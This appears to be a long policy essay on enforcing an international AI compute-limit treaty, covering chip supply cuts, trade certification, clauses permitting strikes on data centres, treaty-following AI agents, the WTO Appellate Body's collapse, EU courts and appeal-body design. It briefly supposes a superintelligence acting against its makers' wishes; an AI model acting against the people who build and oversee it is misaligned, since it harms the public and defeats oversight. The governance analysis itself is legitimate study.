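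Cutting off new chips would not need the offender's cooperation, because so few companies make them. Under the same draft, the technical body could withhold its consent to new deliveries, and sales to countries outside the treaty face a presumption of denial. But the penalty works slowly, so it is better at punishing a breach than at preventing another. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s that last five years on average, and loses a fifth of them each year. After a year without deliveries it would still have 80,000, which at top speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. Supply cuts would also work less well against China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

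The threat of losing trade would put pressure even on states that do not need many chips. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting minimum safety standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

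Each government would normally like the others to bear the cost of enforcement while its own companies keep trading. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification. If Brazil, for example, kept buying from an uncertified country, it could lose its own certificate and its access to other members' markets. Governments would then have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

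Aviation offers some evidence that this can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies on which the proposal is based, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. After a bad audit of Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and the organisation lifted its warning in 2017, all without the involvement of a court.

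But customs officers would find it much harder to tell whether engineers had designed a car using an uncertified model than to tell which country an aircraft comes from. The scheme could also break down if a very large economy, such as the United States, lost its certificate. Each smaller country would have to choose between trade with the United States and trade with everyone else, and many might choose the United States. Certification would be most effective against small and medium-sized states. They would have good reason to want a right of appeal, since a mistaken refusal could cut them off from most of their customers.

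### Force first, review afterwards

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let states use force as a last resort. Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is building, or is about to build, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. These may include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and states must not use them as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

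A state does not need anyone's permission to strike. It must publish a statement of its reasons and targets at the start or as soon as security permits, and the council reviews the action later. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions. The article also applies to countries that never joined the treaty or have left it.

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a state that waited to be attacked would act too late. They also expect governments to act on this fear whatever a treaty says. Open rules would at least deter reckless developers and discourage states from using AI as a pretext for other wars. Their precedents, which include the Stuxnet computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025, show that states do such things but not that the law allows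 them.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Some government lawyers now argue that an attack counts as imminent if waiting would lose the last chance to prevent it.

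Even this broader view assumes that somebody is planning an attack. A company that trains a large model usually wants to sell it, and the danger is that the system might act against its makers' wishes. Existing law does not clearly cover such an accident. The closest precedent is discouraging for the drafters. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

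Parties could reply that they had all consented to strikes by signing the treaty. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can give such permission years ahead and for an unknown target. The government could also try to withdraw its consent just before a strike. If the treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The consent argument also doesn't cover strikes on countries outside the treaty, since they never agreed to them.

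The attacker might also be wrong. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which US officials had linked to nerve gas on the basis of a soil sample. The factory made medicines, and the United States never produced convincing proof that it had made anything else. Evidence about computing could mislead in the same way. In the earlier example of 2,000 chips with no training log, about one in five of the inspectors' combinations of speed and duration put the run within the limit. A court could reverse a wrong finding against that laboratory, but it could not undo an attack that destroyed the site and killed the staff.

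Reviewing a strike afterward would do little to discourage mistakes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto council criticism of their own strikes. In the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 15-member council decides by majority and must report to all the parties. Neither draft provides compensation for victims of a mistaken attack.

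Force can also destroy the inspections a treaty depends on. The nuclear agency knew much more about Iran's uranium before the bombing than it does now. A government whose data centres were attacked would probably bury the next ones and keep their locations secret. An attack on a laboratory in China or the United States could also start a nuclear war, so in practice the clause mainly threatens weaker states.

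Drafters who still want such a clause could require a quick hearing before any attack. The nine days between Israel's first strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American ones would have been enough for a few judges to examine the evidence in secret, much as a domestic judge considers a search warrant. A state could still attack without approval, but it would lose the protection of the other parties' promise not to retaliate. The hearing would let someone other than the attacker review the case for war while there was still time to find a mistake, though it would not solve the problem under the Charter.

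### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

It would be better to make the treaty hard for a state to break in the first place. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that governments could do this by building compliance into the AI agents they use, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own after receiving instructions in ordinary language. A treaty-following agent would obey its government but refuse any order that required it to break a particular treaty.

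Suppose a defence ministry told such an agent to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and to record the work as weather forecasting. The agent would compare the order with the treaty, find that both the run and the false record were illegal, and refuse to do either. Foreign governments could then know that the ministry had kept its promise without reading its files, as long as they knew that it used only agents of this type and had not altered them. Checking this would still take some inspection, but probably less than watching every order a ministry gives.

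According to the article, the idea depends on solving technical, legal and political problems. The article covers only agents that states use, but private companies do most large training runs. A government could also give a forbidden job to human engineers or to an ordinary agent. The proposal would therefore protect a treaty best once governments relied on AI so heavily that working without it would be slow and conspicuous.

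The agents would also have to interpret the treaty, and the article describes two complementary ways of doing this. Agents could apply the same international rules of interpretation as judges do, or the states could write special rules into the treaty and create an arbitral or judicial body to go with them. A compute treaty would probably need both.

An agent could apply the ordinary rules to an obvious breach, such as the ministry's order. It would have more trouble with an unclear clause, such as the one that doesn't say whether successive refinements count as one run. If the United States and China each trained their own agents, each country's agents might learn to read the clause in its favour, and each state would again judge its own case, though more quickly.

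A tribunal could prevent this by ruling on the disputed clause and requiring both governments to update their agents. Inspectors could test with sample orders whether the agents followed the ruling. If an urgent question came up, an agent could pause its task and refer the question to a judge on call. Governments would no doubt want a way to override a refusal, especially in wartime. The treaty could allow this if every override left a record that the tribunal could read, and if the state remained responsible for what the agent did.

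## What keeps a shared appeal court working?

A tribunal can misread a disputed clause, and two tribunals can read the same clause in opposite ways. Governments create appeal bodies to deal with both problems. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did this for trade disputes from 1995 until December 2019, when it had too few members left to hear a case because the United States had blocked every new appointment. The European Union's courts have never run out of judges, and they already have power over rules on AI training.

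### What an appeal adds and what it costs

Investment arbitration has no proper appeal, so conflicting rulings and legal errors can stand. During Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, the government froze gas tariffs, and two American investors, CMS and LG&E, sued it under the same treaty. Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases. One tribunal rejected the plea in 2005 and awarded CMS $133 million. Another accepted it in 2006 for nearly 17 months of the crisis. When Argentina challenged the CMS award, the reviewing committee found clear legal errors in it but let the damages stand, because it could annul an award only on a few narrow grounds that did not include errors of law.

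An appeal body could settle conflicting rulings on a compute treaty for everyone. One panel might rule that a search through 50 versions of a model counts as a single training run, and another might rule that it counts as 50. Without an appeal body, laboratories would not know which searches were legal, and each government would quote the ruling it preferred.

A shared appeal court would not automatically make rulings more accurate. Appeal judges replace the first ruling with their own, so if they heard every case and were as likely to be wrong as the original judges, there would be just as many mistakes. They do better if they have more experience or can concentrate on one or two legal questions, and if losers appeal mainly against weak rulings. Consistent rulings are useful even if they are no more accurate, because a laboratory can plan around a doubtful rule as long as every panel applies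 it.

An appeal also takes time and gives the losing government another chance to obstruct the case. This does less harm if the first ruling stays in force during the appeal, because the loser then gains little by prolonging it. If the appeal suspends the ruling, a laboratory could finish the disputed training run before the judges reach a decision.

### How the Appellate Body worked

Before 1995, a trade panel's report became binding only if every member government agreed, so the loser could block it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, so a report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. Adoption is therefore practically automatic. Governments that gave up their veto wanted some protection against bad rulings, and the right of appeal provided it.

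*Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a paper from Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that the Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Each served a four-year term and could serve a second. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *The WTO Appellate Body lost its ability to function yesterday* (2019), they could uphold, modify or reverse a panel's conclusions, and their ruling bound both sides once the WTO's members had adopted it. They could correct errors of law but not reopen the facts, and they had 60 days to rule, or 90 at most. They could not send a case back to the panel, so part of a dispute could go undecided if the panel had left out a fact that turned out to matter.

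Governments appealed about two-thirds of panel reports. They had made it almost impossible to block a ruling, but they still chose the judges by consensus, so a single government could block an appointment.

### The American objections

The United States objected when appeals at the WTO's Appellate Body overran the deadline and when members finished cases after their terms had ended. It also thought the Appellate Body strayed into questions of fact when it reviewed the meaning of a country's domestic law. South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) lists three further US complaints: that the judges gave opinions on questions they did not need to answer, treated their own rulings as precedents, and created obligations that governments had never accepted.

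Some of the criticism of the WTO's Appellate Body was fair. WTO rules say that an appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days, but from 2011 the Appellate Body often took longer without the parties' agreement. According to the trade lawyer Henry Gao, Rule 15 of its working procedures let a judge whose term had expired finish a pending appeal. The Appellate Body had written this rule itself, and the United States argued that only the member governments could extend a judge's term.

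The charge of overreach is harder to judge. It arose largely from "zeroing", a method American officials used to calculate whether foreign companies were dumping goods, meaning selling them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a company sells shoes for $100 a pair at home and exports one pair at $90 and another at $110. The average export price is $100, so there is no dumping. Under zeroing, officials count the $10 shortfall on the first pair but treat the surplus on the second as zero, giving a dumping margin of $10 on $200 of sales, or 5 per cent. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the method. The United States replied that no WTO agreement mentioned zeroing and that American negotiators would not have signed one that banned it.

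In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. In November 2019 other governments offered a draft decision that met many of the American complaints, including a clearer limit on appeals to questions of law. The United States rejected it and asked why the judges would obey new rules when they had ignored the old ones. It also held up the WTO's 2020 budget until the other members agreed to cut the body's funding sharply.

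Two of the last three judges on the WTO's appeals body finished their terms on 10 December 2019, which left too few to hear a new appeal. The third, Zhao Hong of China, left at the end of November 2020, according to Wu's *'Painful' exit of Chinese member leaves WTO appeals body without a judge*. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* reports that the Biden administration did not lift the American block on appointing judges, so a change of president was not enough to restore the court.

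### Appealing to a court with no judges

A WTO panel report cannot take effect while an appeal against it is pending. Governments could still appeal after the judges left, so a losing government can now file an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". The winner then cannot get permission to retaliate, because that requires an adopted report.

Governments had made 25 of these appeals into the void by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to the head of the WTO's legal affairs division in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States made some of them in the steel and aluminium cases. When the United States won its case over China's retaliation, *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that China would also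 appeal into the void, which it did the next month. Each government was left with a favourable ruling it could not enforce, and both kept their tariffs.

Governments still use the panels, and had brought 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told reporters it was a "myth" that the system had stopped functioning. Over two recent years, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But a settlement is harder to get when both sides know that the loser can walk away. A system that depends on the loser's cooperation would not be good enough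 for a dispute over a dangerous training run.

WTO members have made hardly any progress on dispute reform and missed their own 2024 deadline for restoring a working system. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by two long-time observers of the WTO, found some agreement on helping developing countries use the system but no reported progress on any part of dispute reform since December 2024. In September 2026, members decided they needed to relearn how the system had worked. The next month, the United States objected when the chair tried to summarise members' positions, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

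On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start choosing new judges. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

### The substitute among willing governments

In April 2020 a group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They did not need American consent, because Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules already lets two governments send a case to arbitration if both agree. The MPIA's members promise to use that article for appeals. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* notes that the arrangement lasts only while the Appellate Body cannot function.

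When a panel is about to publish its report in a case between two participants, the side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work. This prevents either side from blocking the report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, then hear the appeal. They have 90 days and may ask the parties to drop minor claims to meet that deadline. Their award binds both sides without a vote of the membership, and the winner can seek permission to retaliate if the loser ignores it.

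Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The European Union's 27 states account for much of the total. China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil also belong.

Arbitrators have decided only two appeals under the arrangement. In December 2022 they upheld most of a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The second case concerned patents on mobile-phone standards. Chinese courts had forbidden patent owners to pursue lawsuits in other countries, with fines of up to a million yuan a day for disobeying. The European Union complained, and a panel largely sided with China. In July 2025, 90 days after the appeal, the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point. China had agreed in advance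 not to block such appeals, knowing it might lose.

Two cases in six years is a thin record. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the promise not to appeal into the void matters more than the number of appeals. She is probably right that some participants accept a panel's ruling because they can no longer avoid it, but nobody can count the appeals this has prevented.

The MPIA binds only governments that have joined. The participants named in WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) do not include the United States, where Nvidia is based; Taiwan, home of the company that makes most advanced AI chips; or South Korea, home of the main suppliers of the memory those chips need. India and Indonesia have not joined either. A government outside the MPIA can agree to the same kind of arbitration for a single case, as Turkey did with the European Union in 2022, but a government that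 expects to lose has little reason to agree.

The MPIA, the interim appeal arrangement at the World Trade Organization (WTO), binds only the members that join it. Brazil has joined, but the United States has not. In November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a WTO panel on extra American duties of up to 37.5 per cent. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains that the rules allow only one such block, so Brazil could get its panel by asking again in December. If Brazil wins, the United States can still keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

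Since 2021, European Union law has allowed the Union to retaliate against a government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, appeals to the WTO Appellate Body even though it cannot hear the case, and refuses arbitration. This gives governments outside the arbitration arrangement a reason to cooperate, but the Union itself decides whether the conditions have been met, and smaller WTO members could not retaliate with much effect.

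Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every member. A compute treaty could likewise start with an appeal body for the parties willing to accept one. But the United States has stayed out of the MPIA for more than six years, which suggests that a working substitute will not by itself attract a government that objects to binding appeals.

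### A dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU courts

The European Union comes closest to a federation of states with a common court for AI. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they must notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, within two weeks, and then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

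Suppose a Spanish company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly on text it bought from another firm. That firm used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the text with a larger model. The company does not notify the Commission, because it thinks only its own training counts. The Commission adds the two figures and gets 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The act's preamble supports the Commission, since it says the total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data. But a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and the company might argue that this one does not cover text bought from another firm.

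The company can also accept the count but argue that its model is an exception, for example because it only predicts how proteins fold. If the Commission rejects this argument, the company has two months to challenge the decision in the General Court, which has two judges from each member state. The judges can examine the facts as well as the law. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it, so the company has to start testing its model.

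The Commission can also fine the company for failing to notify. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. If the company contests the fine, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The losing side in the General Court can appeal to the Court of Justice, which has one judge from each member state. This second appeal covers only questions of law. The Court of Justice could decide whether synthetic data counts, but would normally accept the General Court's finding of how many operations the larger model had used. If it finds an error, it can decide the case itself or, unlike the Appellate Body, send it back to the General Court.

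A case under the Digital Markets Act suggests how long this might take. The Act also uses numerical thresholds to presume that a company is powerful, and lets the company rebut the presumption with evidence. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged its designation in November 2023. The General Court used a fast-track procedure and ruled against ByteDance eight months later, and the designation applied throughout.

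Appeals over fines can take much longer. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates that shut out its rival AMD. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 because the General Court had not properly examined Intel's evidence about the effect of the rebates. The General Court then annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its appeal in October 2024. The appeals corrected a billion-euro mistake, but only after 15 years. That wait is tolerable for a company seeking a refund, but too long for a country that fears its neighbour's training run.

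### Why governments put up with these courts

The Union's governments appoint the judges in Luxembourg by common accord, so any of them could in theory block a nomination, as the United States did at the WTO. But each state proposes its own judges, and a government that blocked another's candidate would expect the same treatment. An expert panel also gives an opinion on each candidate. Most importantly, a judge whose term has ended stays in office until a successor arrives, so a government that blocked every nomination would only keep the judges it disliked in office. The member states put this rule in the court's statute, whereas the WTO's Appellate Body had to adopt Rule 15 itself.

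The Union can also change its laws when it dislikes a judgment. If the Court of Justice ruled that synthetic data did not count, the governments and the European Parliament could amend the AI Act, and no single state could veto the change. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a simpler procedure. Since 1995, WTO members have been able to adopt binding interpretations of most trade agreements by a three-quarters majority, but they never have. A government that objected to the Appellate Body's reading of a rule had almost no other way to change it, which made blocking judges more tempting.

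National courts do much of the enforcement. The ordinary courts of every member state can enforce a fine from the Commission, so officials can seize money from a bank account in Madrid. National judges also apply EU law in their own cases. If a Dutch court and a Polish court disagree about what the AI Act means, they can ask the Court of Justice, and a country's highest courts normally have to. This gives 27 legal systems one reading of each rule without making every litigant go to the court in Luxembourg.

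States that disobey a court's orders can lose money. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds Poland was due to receive.

Unlike EU members, the parties to a compute treaty would probably not share a parliament or a large budget, and their national courts would not be used to following a shared court. The AI Act also excludes military systems, so the EU courts' success with commercial technology is weak evidence of how a government would react if judges ordered it to stop training a military AI model.

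### Why the Union cannot join just any tribunal

The Court of Justice can stop the Union from signing an agreement that threatens the court's role as final interpreter of EU law. In December 2014, in Opinion 2/13, it rejected a draft agreement for the Union to join the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the EU treaties require the Union to join. Under the draft, the European Court of Human Rights could have decided whether the Union or a member state was responsible for a breach, which depends on how EU law divides powers between them. EU states could also have sued each other in that court over matters that belonged before the Court of Justice.

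In a similar case in 2006, the Court of Justice had already held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the United Kingdom, then an EU member, to a law of the sea tribunal over pollution from a nuclear plant at Sellafield. It ruled this way because the Union had its own rules on the subject and its own court to apply them.

In Opinion 1/17, in April 2019, the EU Court of Justice approved the investment tribunal and appeal tribunal in the Union's trade agreement with Canada. The Court accepted them because they would apply only the agreement, treat EU law as a fact, and follow the EU courts' interpretation of it. Their own reading of EU law would not bind anyone in the Union. They also could not question how much protection the Union chooses to give the public, and the Union would decide whether it or a member state should be the defendant.

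An appeal body for a compute treaty would need similar limits. If France accused the Netherlands of failing to report a shipment of chips, and EU law covered the same duty, the case would have to go to the EU's Court of Justice. If Japan made the accusation against France, the treaty's tribunal could hear the case, but the EU would have to say whether it or France should respond. The Council of Europe's AI convention already contains a clause of this kind, under which EU members apply EU rules to each other (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

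Using the same definition of a training run in the treaty and the AI Act would create a legal problem. In 1991 the Court of Justice rejected a planned court for the European Economic Area, partly because that court would have interpreted rules that matched EU law word for word, and its rulings would have influenced how the EU's own courts interpreted the originals. A treaty tribunal that decided whether synthetic data counted under the shared definition could face the same objection. The treaty should therefore state that the tribunal's rulings settle only what the treaty means and leave the AI Act to the EU courts. If the two interpretations then diverged, the Union would have to amend the act to meet its international duties.

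### A court that governments closed together

The Southern African Development Community, a group of states, opened a tribunal in Windhoek in 2005 where private individuals could sue governments. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had broken the community's treaty by seizing land from white farmers without compensating them or letting them go to court, and by discriminating against them by race. Zimbabwe refused to comply and argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over it.

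The tribunal reported Zimbabwe to the summit of heads of government, which could act against a disobedient member. The summit decided by consensus, and Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, took part in it. In August 2010, instead of acting against Zimbabwe, the leaders suspended the tribunal, ordered a review and did not reappoint judges whose terms had ended. The reviewers found that the tribunal had acted lawfully, but in 2011 the leaders extended the suspension, and in 2012 they decided that a new tribunal should hear only disputes between states.

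South Africa's courts gave the farmers a little more. They agreed to enforce an order that Zimbabwe pay the farmers' legal costs, and in 2015 a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government went to auction. In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's president had acted unlawfully when he helped close the tribunal to private people. The ruling embarrassed the South African government but did not reopen the tribunal.

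Better appointment rules would have prevented Zimbabwe alone from leaving the court without judges, but they would not have stopped all the governments from doing so together. Other leaders knew that their own citizens could sue them next. A compute treaty could reduce this danger by starting with disputes between states and claims against the treaty's own officials, which threaten governments less than lawsuits by their citizens.

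The East African Court of Justice annoyed Kenya in 2006 by interfering with the choice of Kenya's members of the regional assembly. Governments quickly amended the treaty, making judges easier to remove and adding an appeal division, so adding an appeal can also be a way to restrain a court. The Caribbean Court of Justice, which opened in 2005, is better protected. An independent commission chooses most of its judges, and a trust fund of about $100 million pays its costs, so no government can cut off its funding by withholding a yearly contribution.

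### Rules for an appeal body

These examples suggest fairly specific rules for a compute treaty.

| Subject | Experience elsewhere | Rule for the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | One government blocked every WTO judge; a commission chooses most Caribbean ones | A commission fills any seat on which governments have not agreed within 60 days |
| End of a term | EU judges stay until a successor arrives | A single nine-year term, and judges stay until a successor arrives |
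| Quorum | The WTO needed three judges and had one | Three of nine judges hear an appeal, with a list of substitutes |
| Funding | The WTO cut its Appellate Body's budget under American pressure | A trust fund that parties pay into when they join |
| Deadlines | WTO appeals overran 90 days | 30 days, on questions of law only, with extensions only if both sides agree |
| Effect during an appeal | An appeal suspends a WTO ruling; EU decisions continue to apply | Safety orders apply at once, and the first ruling becomes final if nobody can hear the appeal |
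| Domestic effect | National courts enforce EU fines | Each party passes a law, before it joins, that lets its courts enforce rulings |
| Changing the rules | WTO members never used their power to correct a reading | Three-quarters of the parties can change an interpretation for future cases |

Longer terms would help even if the other safeguards failed. If one of nine judges' terms ended each year and a government blocked every replacement, the appeal body would take seven years to fall to two judges. The Appellate Body went from seven members to one in about two and a half years. Limiting judges to a single term also removes the threat of losing reappointment, which the Obama administration used against Chang.

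The rule on what happens during an appeal probably matters most. In the earlier example of 2,000 chips, the case could depend on whether repeated calculations count towards the limit. If a panel ruled that they do, it would find that the run broke the limit and order the laboratory to stop using the chips for training. Under the WTO's approach, the government's appeal would suspend that order, and the laboratory could carry on for as long as the appeal body had no judges. Under the proposed rule, the chips would stay idle for up to 30 days while three judges decided what the definition meant. If the appeal body had no judges, the panel's ruling would become final, so leaving the body without judges would not help the losing side.

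This would be expensive for an innocent laboratory. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, it would lose about $2.9 million of computing time in 30 days with 2,000 chips, and $144 million with 100,000, so any bond the accuser posted to cover the loss would have to be large. The judges should also be able to let part of the data centre operate under supervision.

Making the first ruling final also gives winners a reason to keep the appeal body empty. A government that brought many complaints and faced few might prefer to have no appeals. This risk seems smaller than the one at the WTO, because most governments cannot be sure whether they will bring the next complaint or face it, and an independent commission would make the appointments instead of governments.

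The court's rulings would be hard to enforce in American courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the death sentences of a group of Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts could not enforce the order without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the men that summer. A promise in a compute treaty to comply with rulings would have the same weakness. Congress would have to pass a law beforehand to let a federal judge order a company to shut down its chips. Even the European Union generally refuses to let companies rely on WTO rulings in its own courts, to keep room to negotiate. The treaty could limit direct enforcement to a few orders on safety and evidence, and leave disputes over chip sales to governments.

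The United States and China would still dislike appointments they could not veto. Each could instead have a guaranteed seat on the bench, which would give it a voice in the judges' discussions but no power to stop the court's work. The right to change an interpretation by a three-quarters vote would also answer part of the American complaint about overreach, provided that the change applied only to later cases, so the losing state would still have to comply with its ruling.

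A treaty with few parties might not need a separate appeal body. The European Court of Human Rights lets a losing side ask a Grand Chamber of 17 judges to rehear an important case, and five judges first decide whether to allow it. A small compute tribunal could have its own judges rehear cases in the same way, which would be cheaper and would leave governments with only one set of judges to appoint. But judges who work together every day may be reluctant to overrule each other.

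## Which states would have to belong, and on what terms?

Good rules for appointing judges are of little use if the states that own most of the chips never join the treaty. Drafters have to decide which states to admit, what to require of them and how they may leave. Kant began with how each state governs itself.

### Kant's republican condition

The first definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* requires every state to have a republican constitution. Kant expected republics to be slow to start wars, because the citizens who decide would have to fight, pay for the campaign, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up nothing, so he can go to war for a trivial reason and leave his diplomats to justify it.

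Kant defined a republic as a state with a representative government, in which the people who carry out the laws are not the people who make them. He distinguished this from a democracy, in which the whole people both makes and carries out the laws. He thought democracy was bound to be despotic, because nothing would protect a citizen who disagreed. A king could come closer to the republican ideal by governing in a representative spirit. Kant's example is Frederick II of Prussia, who at least described himself as the first servant of the state. Most modern democracies would probably count as republics in Kant's sense, because they elect representatives and separate the two powers to some degree.

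Kant does not say whether his federation would admit states that are not republics. His second article calls for a federation of "free states", which some readers, including the political scientist Michael Doyle, take to mean republics. But "free" may only mean independent. The assembly in The Hague that Kant gave as a precedent consisted largely of ministers from royal courts, and he would have let any neighbouring state join his congress. Kleingeld reads him as holding that nobody may force even a despotic state into a federation, but that every state has a duty to join a voluntary one. That duty would make little sense if the federation turned most states away.

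The republican article therefore looks more like a goal for each state than a condition of membership. Such a condition would also have kept the federation tiny, since there were very few republics in 1795.

### Do democracies fight each other?

Political scientists have tested Kant's prediction, mostly on countries with competitive elections. In 1964 Dean Babst looked at 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between independent countries with elected governments. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal compared pairs of countries year by year, counting threats and minor clashes as well as wars. They found that two democracies were much less likely to clash than other pairs, even after allowing for distance, alliances and military power. In 2006 Jon Pevehouse and Russett reported that international organisations made up mostly of democracies also reduced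 deadly clashes between their members.

The early record of peace between democracies could be partly luck. David Spiro argued in 1994 that wars are so rare, and democracies used to be so few, that a long period without a war between them proves little. Suppose any two countries have a 1 in 2,000 chance of going to war in a given year. Twenty democracies form 190 pairs, so even if democracy made no difference, they would fight about one war in ten years on average, with a 39 per cent chance of none. Luck is a weaker explanation for recent decades. With 80 democracies over 30 years, the same odds would produce about 47 wars, though many of those countries are too far apart to fight.

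Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa suggested another explanation in 1995. They found that democracies were clearly more peaceful towards each other only after 1945, when most of them were allies against the Soviet Union. The peace has outlasted the Soviet Union, which counts against their explanation, but many of these countries are still allies.

Critics also complain that researchers explain away awkward cases. Britain declared war on democratic Finland in 1941, and India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999. Whether these cases count depends on how much fighting makes a war and how free elections must be in a democracy. Critics also question Kant's explanation that citizens avoid war because they suffer its consequences. If he were right, democracies should be peaceful towards everyone, but many studies find that they fight non-democracies about as often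 as other states do.

Democracies have probably been less likely to fight each other since 1945, although nobody has settled why. This is weak support for restricting a court to democracies, because states that avoid war with each other may still disobey judges. The United States ignored the Nicaragua judgment and blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until it had no members. Open societies do have one advantage under a compute treaty, because their journalists and employees are more likely to expose a secret training run.

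### What governments have proposed

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised it. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. They do not mention a court or any other way of settling disputes.

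Stubb would personally prefer an agency within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he wants to keep the form open so that nobody rejects it merely because of the UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*.

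Two more appeals followed in November. France announced the Paris Call for AI safety on 9 November, and 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by 23 November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. At a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). This was a political appeal, not an agreement, with no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

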